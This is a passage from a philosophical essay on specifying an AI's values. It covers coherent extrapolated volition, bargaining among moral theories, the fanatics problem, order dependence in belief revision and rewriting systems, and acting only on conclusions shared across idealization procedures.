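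With real negotiators, the outcome if talks fail is a matter of fact. Bargaining between moral theories or simulated selves is only a metaphor, so someone has to choose what would happen without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates: the "anti-utopia point", where each theory gets the worst result available to it; random dictatorship; and an outcome from outside the bargain, such as the AI doing nothing.

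How the AI groups its decisions matters too. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to reduce the risk of human extinction and giving it to local homeless people. She divides her credence equally between a utilitarian theory, which cares far more about extinction, and common-sense morality, which cares far more about not killing. If the theories bargain over each choice separately, from the anti-utopia point, she tosses a fair coin for each choice, and the expected utility is 0 for each theory. If they bargain over both choices together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, which each theory rates at 9 out of 10.

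Nash bargaining also treats chance oddly. It may recommend that a donor split a budget between poverty and animal welfare, which many people would find sensible. But if each extra pound does as much good as the last, it rates tossing a coin and giving everything to one cause as equally good. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their giving would agree. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, though they admit the comparison isn't clear-cut.

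### Fanatics in parliament

The lottery that gives small groups bargaining power can also give them far too much. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, supposes that a parliament of idealized delegates represents all of humanity, and that a tiny group of fanatics wants the AI to hurt everybody else, whom they regard as heretics, as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely want this and are not just threatening it to win concessions. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise. The heretics' delegates believe that a few votes for that punishment give it some chance of happening, so they offer to vote for a lesser one if the fanatics' delegates do the same.

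Suppose 99 of 100 delegates agree on a future worth 100 to each of them, and the last delegate prefers one worth −10,000 to each of the others. A 1% chance of that future lowers their expected result from 99 to −1, so they would do better to vote for a future worth nothing to them. If the last delegate's preferred future were worth −1,000,000 to each of them, their expected result would be about −9,900, and they would accept a punishment of −9,000 to avoid the gamble. Cederborg points out that the lesser punishment can be as terrible as you like, so long as the AI can think of something far worse. The final plurality vote offers no protection, because by then nearly everyone has agreed to vote for the lesser punishment.

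In a note added to Arbital's page on CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection. If 1% of people would truly prefer to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, "they can steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason to reject random dictatorship as the starting point for negotiations. He adds that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He thinks people at our present level of intelligence probably shouldn't have tried anyway.

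His acceptance creates a difficulty for another part of the same page, which says that animal-rights activists need not fear CEV. Most people would gain little from hurting animals, so a small minority that strongly objected could prevent it by using its limited influence on that issue. The activists and the fanatics would both use a small share of the seats to get what they care about most. The difference seems to be that the activists want to prevent harm and the fanatics want to cause it, which has no effect on the outcome under a rule that counts only votes and strength of feeling.

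Better reflection would probably remove the wish to torture heretics in many cases, but Cederborg deliberately assumes that extrapolation works perfectly and still leaves some fanatics. If endpoints depend on the path a person takes, it would be surprising if nobody among eight billion people kept that wish. The problem could even arise within one person. Muehlhauser and Williamson conceded that a parliament of idealized Maras might prefer ordinary Mara dead, and under the lottery even a small faction with that view would have bargaining power.

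Changing the baseline helps, but each alternative has a drawback. The danger remains if bargaining starts from the anti-utopia point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two theories disagree about two options, the bargaining solution from that point is the same lottery as random dictatorship, so the fanatics' future would again get a 1% chance. If the AI does nothing when talks fail, nobody has to accept a result worse than inaction. But a single fanatic who would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished could then block every agreement.

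Dropping the pretence of a lottery and letting a majority decide would take away the fanatics' leverage. Cederborg objects that any solid majority, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes instead to filter preferences before the bargaining starts. The AI would ignore any preference about Steve unless the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of the AI taking it into account. This removes the fanatics' wish to punish Steve, so they have nothing to threaten him with. Cederborg thinks the same argument counts against any AI that does what a group wants, because in a group of billions Steve has almost no say over which preferences about him the AI adopts.

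The filter looks like an improvement, since it removes the extortion under almost any ordinary reading of its terms. But someone still has to decide which preferences are about Steve. If he beats his dog and his neighbour wants the AI to stop him, her wish concerns both Steve and the dog. If it counts as a preference about Steve, the AI must ignore it, because Steve won't approve of it and it isn't motivated by concern for his well-being. A matching rule for preferences about dogs could protect the dog, but only if the designers had decided that the filter should protect dogs' interests.

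## Formal results on making order irrelevant

If Mara reached the same endpoint whatever order she heard her arguments in, she would not need averaging, voting or bargaining to settle on one. Logicians, statisticians and computer scientists have worked out when a series of inputs gives the same result in any order. Their theorems are about beliefs, probabilities and strings of symbols, so they may not carry over to values.

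### Why the last speaker wins

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something that contradicts them. The standard model, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who presented it in *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. To revise the set by a new sentence, the agent removes enough to stop believing the sentence's negation, then adds the sentence.

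The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for belief revision, and two of them are enough to make order matter. Success requires the agent to accept the new sentence. Consistency requires the resulting beliefs not to contradict one another, unless the new sentence is itself a contradiction. Suppose an agent revises its beliefs first by the claim that future generations matter as much as people alive now, and then by the negation of that claim. It ends up believing the negation, whereas the reverse order would leave it believing the original claim.

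1. If Mara hears A and then not-A, Success makes her believe not-A at the end, and Consistency stops her from also believing A.
2. If she hears not-A and then A, she ends up believing A and not believing not-A, for the same reasons.

The proof assumes nothing about what Mara believed beforehand or how she decides what to give up. So if inputs can contradict one another, no rule that satisfies both postulates is order independent. Preferring old beliefs to new ones doesn't remove the dependence on order, because Mara then believes the first speaker instead of the last.

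Success is also the most controversial of the six. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an agent may reasonably find some statements so implausible that nothing could make her believe them. If Mara would never accept that cruelty for amusement is fine, no order of arguments can persuade her of it, but order can still affect whether she accepts statements she hasn't ruled out.

A rule that lets new information override everything else gives great power to whoever arranges the inputs. *Iterated belief revision* (2025) classifies revision rules by the belief states they can reach. One rule, very radical revision, accepts the new information and rejects everything that contradicts it. The paper proves that, under this rule, for any ranking of possible situations by plausibility, except one that ranks them all equal, some sequence of inputs leads to that ranking from every starting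 point. If Mara followed this rule, an adviser who chose what she heard, and when, could lead her to almost any ranking.

The AGM postulates put few limits on how beliefs change over a series of inputs, so Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, added four more. Under one of these, called C2, if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the resulting beliefs are the same as if the earlier one had never arrived. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) describes a standard objection. If you learn that an adder and a multiplier both work, and then that the multiplier does not, C2 makes you give up your belief that the adder works, although the second input gives no evidence against it.

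### Evidence that multiplies

Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in. The agent multiplies her odds on a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose Mara gives odds of 1 to 4 that fish feel pain, and reads a brain study with a ratio of 6 and a behavioural study with a ratio of 1/3. Her odds become ¼ × 6 × ⅓ = ½, whichever study she reads first. If the studies are related, the ratio for the later one must be calculated given the result of the earlier one, but the product is still the same in both orders because it equals the likelihood ratio for the two studies together.

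This method treats evidence as certain once the agent has it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light. The agent sets a new probability for a claim but doesn't change how probable she thinks other claims are if that claim is true, or if it is false. Suppose Mara is 90% confident that fishing for sport is wrong if fish feel pain, and 10% confident if they don't. If an experience leads her to set the probability that fish feel pain at 0.8, her confidence that sport fishing is wrong becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

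If a later experience leads her to set the probability of fish pain at 0.3, her confidence that sport fishing is wrong falls to 0.34. If she instead sets it at 0.3 and then 0.8, her confidence ends at 0.74, so the last input again determines the result. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) suggests that one remedy may be to take in the two pieces of evidence jointly.

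Another remedy, which the philosopher Hartry Field found in 1978, is to describe each experience by how much it multiplies the odds. The table starts from a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1.

| What Mara does | Probability after the first experience | Probability after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the probability to 0.8, then to 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sets the probability to 0.3, then to 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
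| Multiplies the odds by 4, then by ½ | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Multiplies the odds by ½, then by 4 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The mathematician Carl Wagner thinks that the apparent problem with Jeffrey's rule comes from misdescribing what the agent learned. He recounts in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap told Jeffrey in the late 1950s that a new probability reflects all of the agent's evidence, old and new. When Mara goes from 0.8 to 0.3, her odds fall from 4 to 3/7, so they are multiplied by 3/28. If she had learned the same thing first, she would have gone from 0.5 to about 0.1. Her other lesson would then have multiplied her odds by 4 and brought her to 0.3, so the same two lessons lead to 0.3 in either order. Setting 0.3 first and 0.8 second involves two different lessons.

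Wagner wrote in 2002 that the supposed order dependence had caused "much unjustified concern". He proved that two sequences of updates end in the same probabilities if they have the same factors and, under some regularity conditions, only if they do. The factors must multiply odds. Jeffrey had tried multiplying probabilities instead, but an update from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the probability by 1.6, and applying that factor to 0.7 would give an impossible 1.12.

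Garber objected to Field's theory in 1980 by asking what happens when somebody has the same experience repeatedly. If a pamphlet multiplies Mara's odds by 4 each time she reads it, ten readings take her from even odds to more than a million to one. Field had treated the factor as the direct effect of a physical stimulus, but Wagner replies that the mathematics doesn't depend on this. If the factor measures what Mara learns, a second reading should have a factor close to 1. That seems right, but then somebody has to judge how much of each input is new.

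Field's factors also help to choose between ways of averaging an ensemble. Some methods give the same answer whether people pool their probabilities before or after they all learn the same evidence. Wagner (2010) proved in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity* that these are exactly the methods that also do so for uncertain evidence expressed as ratios of new to old odds. Suppose two versions of Mara have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, and both learn something with a factor of 4. If they average their probabilities first, they get about 0.90, and if they average afterwards, about 0.89. If they instead take the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product), they get odds of 12 either way. So order independence can rule out an ordinary average, but it doesn't determine how much weight each version gets, since weighted geometric means are also order-independent.

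### Merging everything at once

An agent whose beliefs don't come with probabilities can't combine evidence by multiplying odds, but it can still avoid processing the evidence in sequence. Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006), in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, argue that there is usually no reason to favour recent information about a world that isn't changing. If three friends leave messages on your answering machine about a party you missed, the order of the messages doesn't matter. Historians may give more weight to older reports because they are closer to the event.

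Delgrande and colleagues would give each input, including Mara's earlier beliefs, a level of reliability and merge all the inputs at once, with more reliable ones taking precedence. They build on conditions that the logicians Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published in 2002 for merging inputs of equal reliability. Ordinary belief revision is the special case in which each input has its own level and later inputs rank higher. *Merging with integrity constraints* (1999) shows that the earlier commutative revision operators of Paolo Liberatore and Marco Schaerf, for which the order of two inputs makes no difference, are also a special case of merging.

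If one input supports A and an equally reliable one supports not-A, a merging agent can have no view about A. For order not to matter, the agent must remember the inputs. Suppose Mara remembers only her latest conclusion. If she hears A, not-A and A, she believes A, then has no view, then believes A again. If she hears the same inputs in the order A, A, not-A, she ends with no view.

With a full record of the inputs, their order can't matter, but the method of merging them can. In the first case below, all the friends are equally reliable.

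- Two friends say that Ivo was at the party and one says he wasn't. One method considers every consistent set of messages to which no other message could be added, and accepts only what all these sets imply, so it leaves the matter open. Another considers only the largest consistent sets, so it concludes that Ivo was there.
- The most reliable friend says that Ivo was there, a less reliable one says he wasn't, and the least reliable says that Noor was there. A method called best-out works down the levels and stops at the first contradiction, so it loses the message about Noor. Other methods skip the contradiction and keep her.
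- One friend says that Ivo and Noor were both there, and a more reliable friend says that Noor wasn't. If the first friend sent a single message, a standard method drops all of it. If he sent one message about each person, the method keeps the one about Ivo.

Whoever sets up the merging must therefore decide whether repetition counts, where one argument ends and the next begins, and how reliable each input is. Choosing a merging method resembles choosing a voting rule. Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, discuss links between merging and social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences.

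Delgrande and colleagues found a set of conditions that only one method satisfies when every input has its own level of reliability. The agent starts with the most reliable input and works down, accepting each one that is consistent with what she has already accepted. But the conditions include C2, the postulate that gives the wrong answer about the adder, and without it other methods also qualify.

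### Confluence

Computer scientists also ask whether order matters in programs that simplify an expression step by step, where several steps may be possible at once. *Partial monoids* (2010) gives the standard definitions. A system is terminating if no series of steps can go on forever. It is confluent if any two states reachable from the same start, in any number of steps, can both lead to a common state. It is locally confluent if this holds for any two states one step from the same start. In a terminating and confluent system, every start has exactly one final result.

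By Newman's lemma, a terminating system is confluent if and only if it is locally confluent. This makes confluence much easier to check, because one only has to look at single-step forks.

Suppose Mara holds three judgments, and is most confident of Animals and least confident of Forests.

- Animals: the pain of animals matters for its own sake.
- Humans only: nothing matters for its own sake except human interests.
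- Forests: a forest can matter for its own sake.

The judgment Humans only contradicts both Animals and Forests, which are compatible with each other. Mara repeatedly picks two judgments that conflict and drops the one she is less sure of. The process must stop, because each step removes a judgment. If she starts with Animals and Humans only, she drops Humans only and keeps both Animals and Forests. If she starts with Humans only and Forests, she drops Forests, then drops Humans only, and keeps only Animals. The result depends on the order in which she resolves the conflicts, even though her confidence in each judgment was fixed in advance.

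The two paths end differently because once Mara drops Forests at the first choice, she cannot get it back, even though she later rejects the only judgment that counted against it. She can fix the procedure by restoring any dropped judgment that no longer conflicts with anything she holds. Both paths then end with Animals and Forests, the same result as merging the three judgments in order of confidence.

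Newman's lemma fails if the process need not stop. Suppose Mara wavers between leaning towards X and leaning towards Y. From either leaning, she can settle on that option permanently or swing to the other leaning. The system is locally confluent, because after swinging she can still swing back and settle on the option she left. But it is not confluent, because she can end up settled on either X or Y. *A Formalization of Abstract Rewriting in Agda* (2026) proves a version of the lemma with a weaker condition than termination. In its example, an expression can switch between two forms for ever, but if it settles, it always settles on the same result.

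No algorithm can check every set of rules for confluence, even when the process always stops. *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026) shows this for rules that replace parts of a circle of letters and shorten the circle at every step. This is a smaller obstacle for Mara than it sounds, because the result is about whether the order of steps matters across all possible starting points. For one starting point and a process that must stop, an AI could in principle try every path.

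### From beliefs to values

An AGM agent already believes everything that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted this as describing what people are committed to believing, since nobody actually draws every conclusion. An AGM agent would learn nothing from an argument that only draws out what its beliefs imply, but much of Mara's reflection consists of hearing such arguments. The model removes part of the problem of order by leaving out part of reflection.

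It is also unclear what Field's factors would measure for values. For fish, the factor depends on how much more likely a study's result would be if fish felt pain. If there are no facts about whether liberty matters more than equality, there is no such likelihood. Mara could still assign each argument a factor and multiply them, but she would need to fix the factors before hearing the arguments, because otherwise what she had already heard might affect them. Suppose she starts with even odds between X and Y. If she assigns two arguments factors of 3 and ½, she favours X by 3 to 2. If she assigns them 2 and ⅓ instead, she favours Y by 3 to 2. Neither result depends on the order of the arguments, but the choice between X and Y now depends entirely on the factors.

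Order independence is a good test for some faults in reasoning. Suppose a moving story, heard alone, would multiply Mara's odds on some conclusion by 8. A warning that such stories mislead people has no effect on her odds by itself, but after hearing both she thinks the story deserves a factor of only 2. If she hears the warning first, she multiplies her odds by 2 when she hears the story. If she hears the story first, she multiplies them by 8, and should then multiply them by ¼ when she hears the warning. People who never go back to discount a first impression will fail the test, and they seem to be making a mistake.

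Some bad procedures are also order independent. One ignores every argument and always returns Z. Another admits only the arguments that Mara's adviser likes, then weighs all of them in a fixed way.

The test can also exclude lessons that seem reasonable. Suppose Mara gives a stranger's interests 0.2 of the weight she gives her own. One experience convinces her that she has been giving strangers half the weight they deserve, so she doubles it. Another convinces her that nobody's interests should count for less than 0.3. If she doubles first, she gets 0.4, which already satisfies the minimum. If she adopts the minimum first, her weight rises to 0.3 and then doubles to 0.6. She could decide that the doubling lesson was about her original weight, and so apply it to 0.2 in both cases. That works if she remembers the original weight and always applies minimums last, which means ranking some kinds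 of moral lesson above others. People who think of rights as minimums would probably accept that ranking, but people who think that large enough benefits can outweigh a right might not.

The hardest cases are experiences that change how Mara judges other experiences. A year in a monastery might teach her to trust only the judgments she makes when she is calm, while a year of nursing might teach her to trust only those she makes when moved by someone's suffering. After either year, she would discount much of what the other could teach her. Ranking the two experiences by reliability would restore order independence, but they disagree about whether calm or sympathy is more reliable. Delgrande and colleagues set aside a related kind of change, in which an agent revises the background ordering by which it judges what is plausible. They note that if the agent accepts the new information and otherwise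 changes this ordering as little as possible, the process no longer treats old and new information symmetrically.

Order independence can allow changes that Mara can't undo. Someone who comes to see enslaved people as her equals may never again take a defence of slavery seriously, but the order doesn't matter if she would reach the same view whenever she had the relevant experiences. Order independence fails when each of two experiences would close her mind to the other. Programmers who insisted on it would then have to rank the monastery and the nursing, drop one of them or drop both. Ranking them or dropping one would largely determine Mara's endpoint, and dropping both might deprive her of two real sources of moral understanding. A cult that taught her to distrust all outsiders would conflict with other experiences in the same way. Few people would mind leaving out the cult, but programmers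 would need a reason other than order independence to exclude it and keep the nursing.

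## Acting only on conclusions that all procedures share

Programmers with no fair reason to drop either the monastery or the nursing could run Mara's reflection each way and let the AI act only on the invariant conclusions, which appear in all the endpoints. If cruelty for amusement is wrong according to endpoints X, Y and Z, the AI can prevent it before anyone has decided which endpoint is Mara's. If the endpoints differ about forests, the AI needs some other instruction.

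### Agreement in CEV

The word "coherent" in CEV refers to a rule of this kind. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes converge, and to leave options open and wait for people to decide where humanity's course is unpredictable. He later explained that the word does not mean a person's extrapolated wishes are sure to be coherent. The rule therefore also applies to a single person such as Mara. An AI run on one extrapolated human should "only act on the coherent parts", and if the extrapolation could settle in several places, it should keep acceptable options open and not choose between them.

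Yudkowsky's version requires less than unanimity. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

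He gave some reasons to expect agreement. Extrapolation should remove the many disputes that come from factual mistakes or hasty thinking. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, since two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone and so wanted compatible things. If people's wishes still did not cohere, he would accept that humanity wants nothing in the relevant sense.

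Yudkowsky changed his mind about the rule before he finished the paper. If changing the starting procedure takes broad agreement, people may be stuck with the programmers' first attempt. A rule that requires compromise is also very hard to abolish if abolishing it requires compromise. He therefore moved his rules about agreement to a list of arrangements that humanity might later choose to live under, and suggested that a strong enough majority might need the power to rewrite the starting procedure completely. Anyone who proposes a unanimity rule also has to decide whether repealing it would require unanimity.

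### Partial orderings and admissible readings

The economist Amartya Sen used a similar rule to compare people's welfare. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he considers Nero enjoying himself while Rome burns. We can conclude that the Romans were worse off in total without knowing exactly how Nero's pleasure compares with other people's suffering, because no reasonable comparison would make his pleasure larger. Sen's method ranks one state of affairs above another only if it does better on every reasonable comparison. This gives a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

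The method can help people choose between the procedures P and Q that Mara, Ivo and Noor compared behind the veil. P gave them 9, 1 and 5 units of satisfaction, and Q gave them 4 each. Suppose Noor's units are worth the same as Mara's, and each of Ivo's is worth *u* of Mara's. P's total exceeds Q's by 6 − 3*u*, so P is better if *u* is below 2 and Q is better if it is above 2. People who place *u* anywhere between a half and one and a half can agree on P without settling its exact value, provided they all judge by totals. If some of them think *u* might be 5, the method leaves P and Q unranked.

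Logicians have a similar method for truth, called supervaluation, which Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1966. Kit Fine applied it to vague words in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). "Bald" has no exact boundary, so Fine considers every admissible way of drawing one. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. A man with no hair is bald on every admissible boundary, while a man with thinning hair may be neither bald nor not bald. On this approach, "Mara values forests" is true if every admissible procedure returns that judgment, and neither true nor false if they disagree.

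Every way of drawing the boundary of baldness puts it at some exact number of hairs, so it is true that there is an exact boundary, but it isn't true of any particular number that the boundary lies there. Mara's procedures can produce the same pattern. Suppose a river is about to flood a town. X ranks evacuating by the north road first, evacuating by the south road second, and doing nothing last. Y reverses the first two. Both rank evacuating above doing nothing, but they differ on which road to use. An AI that takes only actions that every procedure ranks first will therefore do nothing, which both rank last.

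Sen discusses a similar case in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997): Buridan's ass, which starved because it could not decide between two haystacks. Even if it could not rank the haystacks, it could reasonably have eaten either, since both were better than starving. Likewise, an AI could reject any option if there is another available option that every procedure prefers to it, and then take any option that remains. An AI following this rule would save the town. But if the remaining options differ as much as X and Y do about how to treat animals, taking any of them is the arbitrary choice that the rule was meant to avoid.

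### When agreement is evidence

Every model simplifies, so the biologist Richard Levins recommended in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) that a problem be studied with several models that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one of them, and so "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In his example, three kinds of model all predicted that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to live in a broad range of conditions.

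The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurement and perception in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). We have more reason to think something is real if we can detect it in several independent ways, such as by sight and by touch. He also warned that methods may be less independent than they look. For example, in several mathematical models, natural selection acting on whole groups of animals had seemed rarely important, but the biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak.

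In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology (1966)* (1993), Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argue that if we know at least one of a set of models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if the models are all false, it isn't clear why their agreement should count as evidence, because it may come from something they share and not from the world.

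A small chance that the procedures share a flaw can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose, for the moment, that there is a fact about whether the pain of fish matters, and that each procedure has an 80% chance of getting it right. One "yes" then multiplies Mara's odds that it matters by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each further independent "yes" multiplies them by 4 again. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that the procedures share a flaw that makes them all answer "yes" regardless of the truth.

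| Procedures, all answering "yes" | Odds multiplied by, if independent | Odds multiplied by, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3.9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 |

Given the possible flaw in the procedures, agreement among ten is weaker evidence than agreement among three. Even if the pain of fish does matter, ten sound procedures would all reach that conclusion only 11% of the time, so agreement among all ten suggests that something is wrong with them.

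Levins replied to Orzack and Sober the same year. If each model combines a common core with one of several other assumptions, and these assumptions cover all the possibilities, then a result that all the models share follows from the core alone. We need evidence other than the models' agreement to show that the core is true.

### Twenty-nine analyses of one dataset

A study in which many teams applied their own methods to the same question gives some idea of how much agreement to expect. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on more than 2,000 footballers in England, France, Germany and Spain, and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams commented on each other's methods before finalizing their analyses.

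The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found that dark-skinned players had significantly higher odds, and nine found no significant effect. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their expertise, their earlier beliefs and other teams' ratings of their work did not readily explain why the results differed.

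A rule of acting only on unanimous findings would leave open whether dark-skinned players get more red cards, even though more than two thirds of the teams found that they do. The rule would still allow the weaker conclusion that the data show no significant sign of bias against light-skinned players, since no team found a significant effect in that direction. Even a unanimous finding could have been wrong, because all the teams relied on the same skin-tone ratings, which people had made from photographs, and errors in those ratings could have affected all 29 results.

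These teams had the same data and were answering a factual question. Procedures for reflecting on values might well reach more varied conclusions, since they would differ in what counts as a good reason as well as in how to weigh it.

### If reflection makes the values

If Mara's values are whatever good reflection returns, her procedures have no independent fact to detect, so it makes no sense to give each an 80% chance of being right. Their agreement could still be evidence of what other procedures would return. If thirty procedures drawn at random all return the same judgment, we can be about 95% confident that at least nine tenths of the procedures we drew from would return it too. This result depends on how we draw them, and choosing how to draw them raises the same difficulty as weighting an ensemble.

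Levins's reply also suggests that agreement among procedures could be evidence about Mara herself. Her procedures share a core that includes her current attitudes, so a judgment that emerges however she reflects probably comes from those attitudes and not from the choice of method, which is what a subjectivist wants to know. But the procedures may also share their programmers' assumptions. If every programmer assumes that people judge best when they are calm, the procedures might all reject a judgment that Mara would have kept if she had been allowed to reflect while angry.

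Apart from any evidence it provides, agreement among procedures may also have authority because a choice of procedure that doesn't affect the outcome isn't arbitrary. If the AI uses solitary deliberation to conclude that cruelty for amusement is wrong, Ivo has no complaint, because his own procedure would have reached the same conclusion. This seems the best argument for the rule, since it works whether or not there are independent facts about value.

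The argument applies only to people whose preferred procedure is in the set or would give the same result. It also assumes that they accept idealization. Even if every procedure left Mara indifferent to her own children, she could still object to following any of them.

### The price of unanimity

If ten independent procedures each have a 90% chance of returning a given verdict, all ten will return it only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). With twenty procedures, the chance falls to 12%, and with fifty, to about half of one percent. Procedures that resemble one another will usually agree more often, but we learn less from their agreement.

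Accepting a verdict from fewer than ten would let more through. The table gives the chance that a verdict passes under three thresholds.

| Chance that each procedure returns the verdict | All ten | At least nine | At least eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

A threshold of eight accepts most verdicts that nearly every procedure would return and few of those that divide them evenly, but any threshold short of unanimity can produce contradictions. Suppose there is money for only two of three projects, a hospital, a school and a park, and each of three procedures would fund a different pair. Each project has the support of two procedures, so a two-thirds threshold approves all three, although every procedure agrees that the money will pay for only two. The same can happen with a threshold of nine out of ten, if there are ten projects and money for nine.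 Unanimous judgments can't contradict one another as long as each procedure's own conclusions are consistent.

Programmers could also try different sets of procedures until one set produced agreement. If each independent attempt has a 35% chance of success, two attempts have a 58% chance and sixteen have a 99.9% chance. Yudkowsky would let an AI do a little of this, by varying how far it extrapolates and trying two orders of evaluation, and then have it give up if people's wishes still did not cohere. The AI should look only for coherence and accept the first good enough result, and a person he calls the Last Judge should check that the result makes sense. Even with these limits, agreement found by searching is less impressive than agreement on the first attempt.

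### Who belongs in the set

Unanimity has an advantage over averaging because duplicate entries don't affect it. Mara's allies gain nothing by entering ten versions of solitary deliberation, since ten identical endpoints rule out no more than one does. But one dissenting entry can remove a conclusion that all the others share. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* makes a similar point about sets of probability functions, saying that adding members can only take preferences away. Someone who wants to stop an AI from protecting forests needs to enter only one procedure that ends in indifference to forests, and those who want forests protected can look for a reason to exclude that procedure.

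The set can't include every procedure, because if it contains one as absurd as Yudkowsky's potted plant, its members will share almost no conclusions. The same contributor suggests dropping any candidate that is less plausible than another available one, so several remain only if nobody can say which of them is more plausible. On this view, there is no point in consulting a wider set when the narrow one leaves a question open, because the wider set will leave it open too.

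This seems sensible for probabilities, where people can use evidence to argue about plausibility. But Mara would have to judge the plausibility of procedures by her present values, which the procedures are supposed to improve. The standard is also severe, because a procedure that seems even slightly worse than another loses its veto.

Alternatively, each person affected could nominate one procedure, so nobody could complain that theirs was missing. But hardly any conclusion would be shared by all eight billion nominated procedures. A fanatic could not make the AI punish heretics, because others would disagree, but his nomination could stop the AI from protecting heretics from him.

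### When the procedures disagree

When the procedures disagree, the AI falls back on a default, which may decide more questions than the agreement does. None of Yudkowsky's defaults, such as waiting, asking a programmer or shutting down, is neutral. If one procedure would protect fish and another would not, an AI that does nothing lets the fishing fleets keep working, which matches the second procedure's conclusion. If the AI instead asks the people alive today, their present wishes will settle the questions on which reflection gives no single answer.

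Keeping options open is a better default when one choice is irreversible. An AI that spares an ancient forest this year can still let people fell it next year, but it can't restore the forest once it is gone. However, waiting can also do harm. Suppose endpoint X favours flooding a valley because a city needs water now, and endpoint Y favours saving the village there. Leaving the valley dry for twenty years preserves both options, but in the meantime Y is fully satisfied and the city goes without the water. How bad this is by X's standards depends on how much weight X gives to the shortage, so even a cautious default favours some endpoints over others.

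Yudkowsky's lower standard for prevention has a related problem. An AI that eradicates malaria could be described as preventing deaths, which would need little agreement, or as steering towards a world without the malaria parasite, which would need a lot. He distinguishes prevention from steering by how narrow a slice of the possible futures the AI would rule out or aim for. But the size of a slice can depend on how we describe the possibilities, as with the factory that makes cubes.

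### A floor that no extrapolated wish may override

*Position* proposes fixing some rules in advance instead of waiting for agreement. An AI would aim to solve people's actual problems competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. If it could not help a user within these constraints, it would refuse. It would otherwise adapt to people's different values, for instance by giving different career advice to people who care more about family and people who care more about independence.

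The floor would require an AI to be honest even if every procedure in the set led to the conclusion that it should sometimes lie. Suppose idealized humanity approved of kind lies, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances of success so that patients keep taking it. An AI following CEV alone would tell those lies, but the floor would prohibit them.

An obvious objection is that the floor belongs to one culture, the West since the Enlightenment. *Position* grants that any defence of it comes from within some tradition, but argues that its parts differ from other values because each has a benchmark outside people's preferences. Accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system itself takes to be true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone. These benchmarks help to check whether an AI keeps to the floor, but they don't explain why it should.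 For example, a patient can find out that her doctor lied to her and still wonder whether the lie was wrong.

Yudkowsky opposed writing such rules into the starting procedure. He expected to get at least three wrong if he wrote down ten inalienable rights, so he preferred to let humanity's extrapolated will determine the bill of rights. The floor has only four parts, but if each independently had a 90% chance of being a good permanent rule, the chance that all four were good would be only about 66%. To lower this risk, *Position* proposes that developers publish the floor in numbered versions, with reasons, and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. The floor would then constrain an AI's inferences about what people would want, but actual people could still change the floor.

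## Models of ratification and of who writes the menu

If affected people can change an AI's floor, they could also decide which idealization procedure it uses. Programmers could then tell anyone who disliked the outcome that the public had approved the procedure. The strength of that answer depends on what people knew when they voted and who chose the options.

### Approval before, after and by the result

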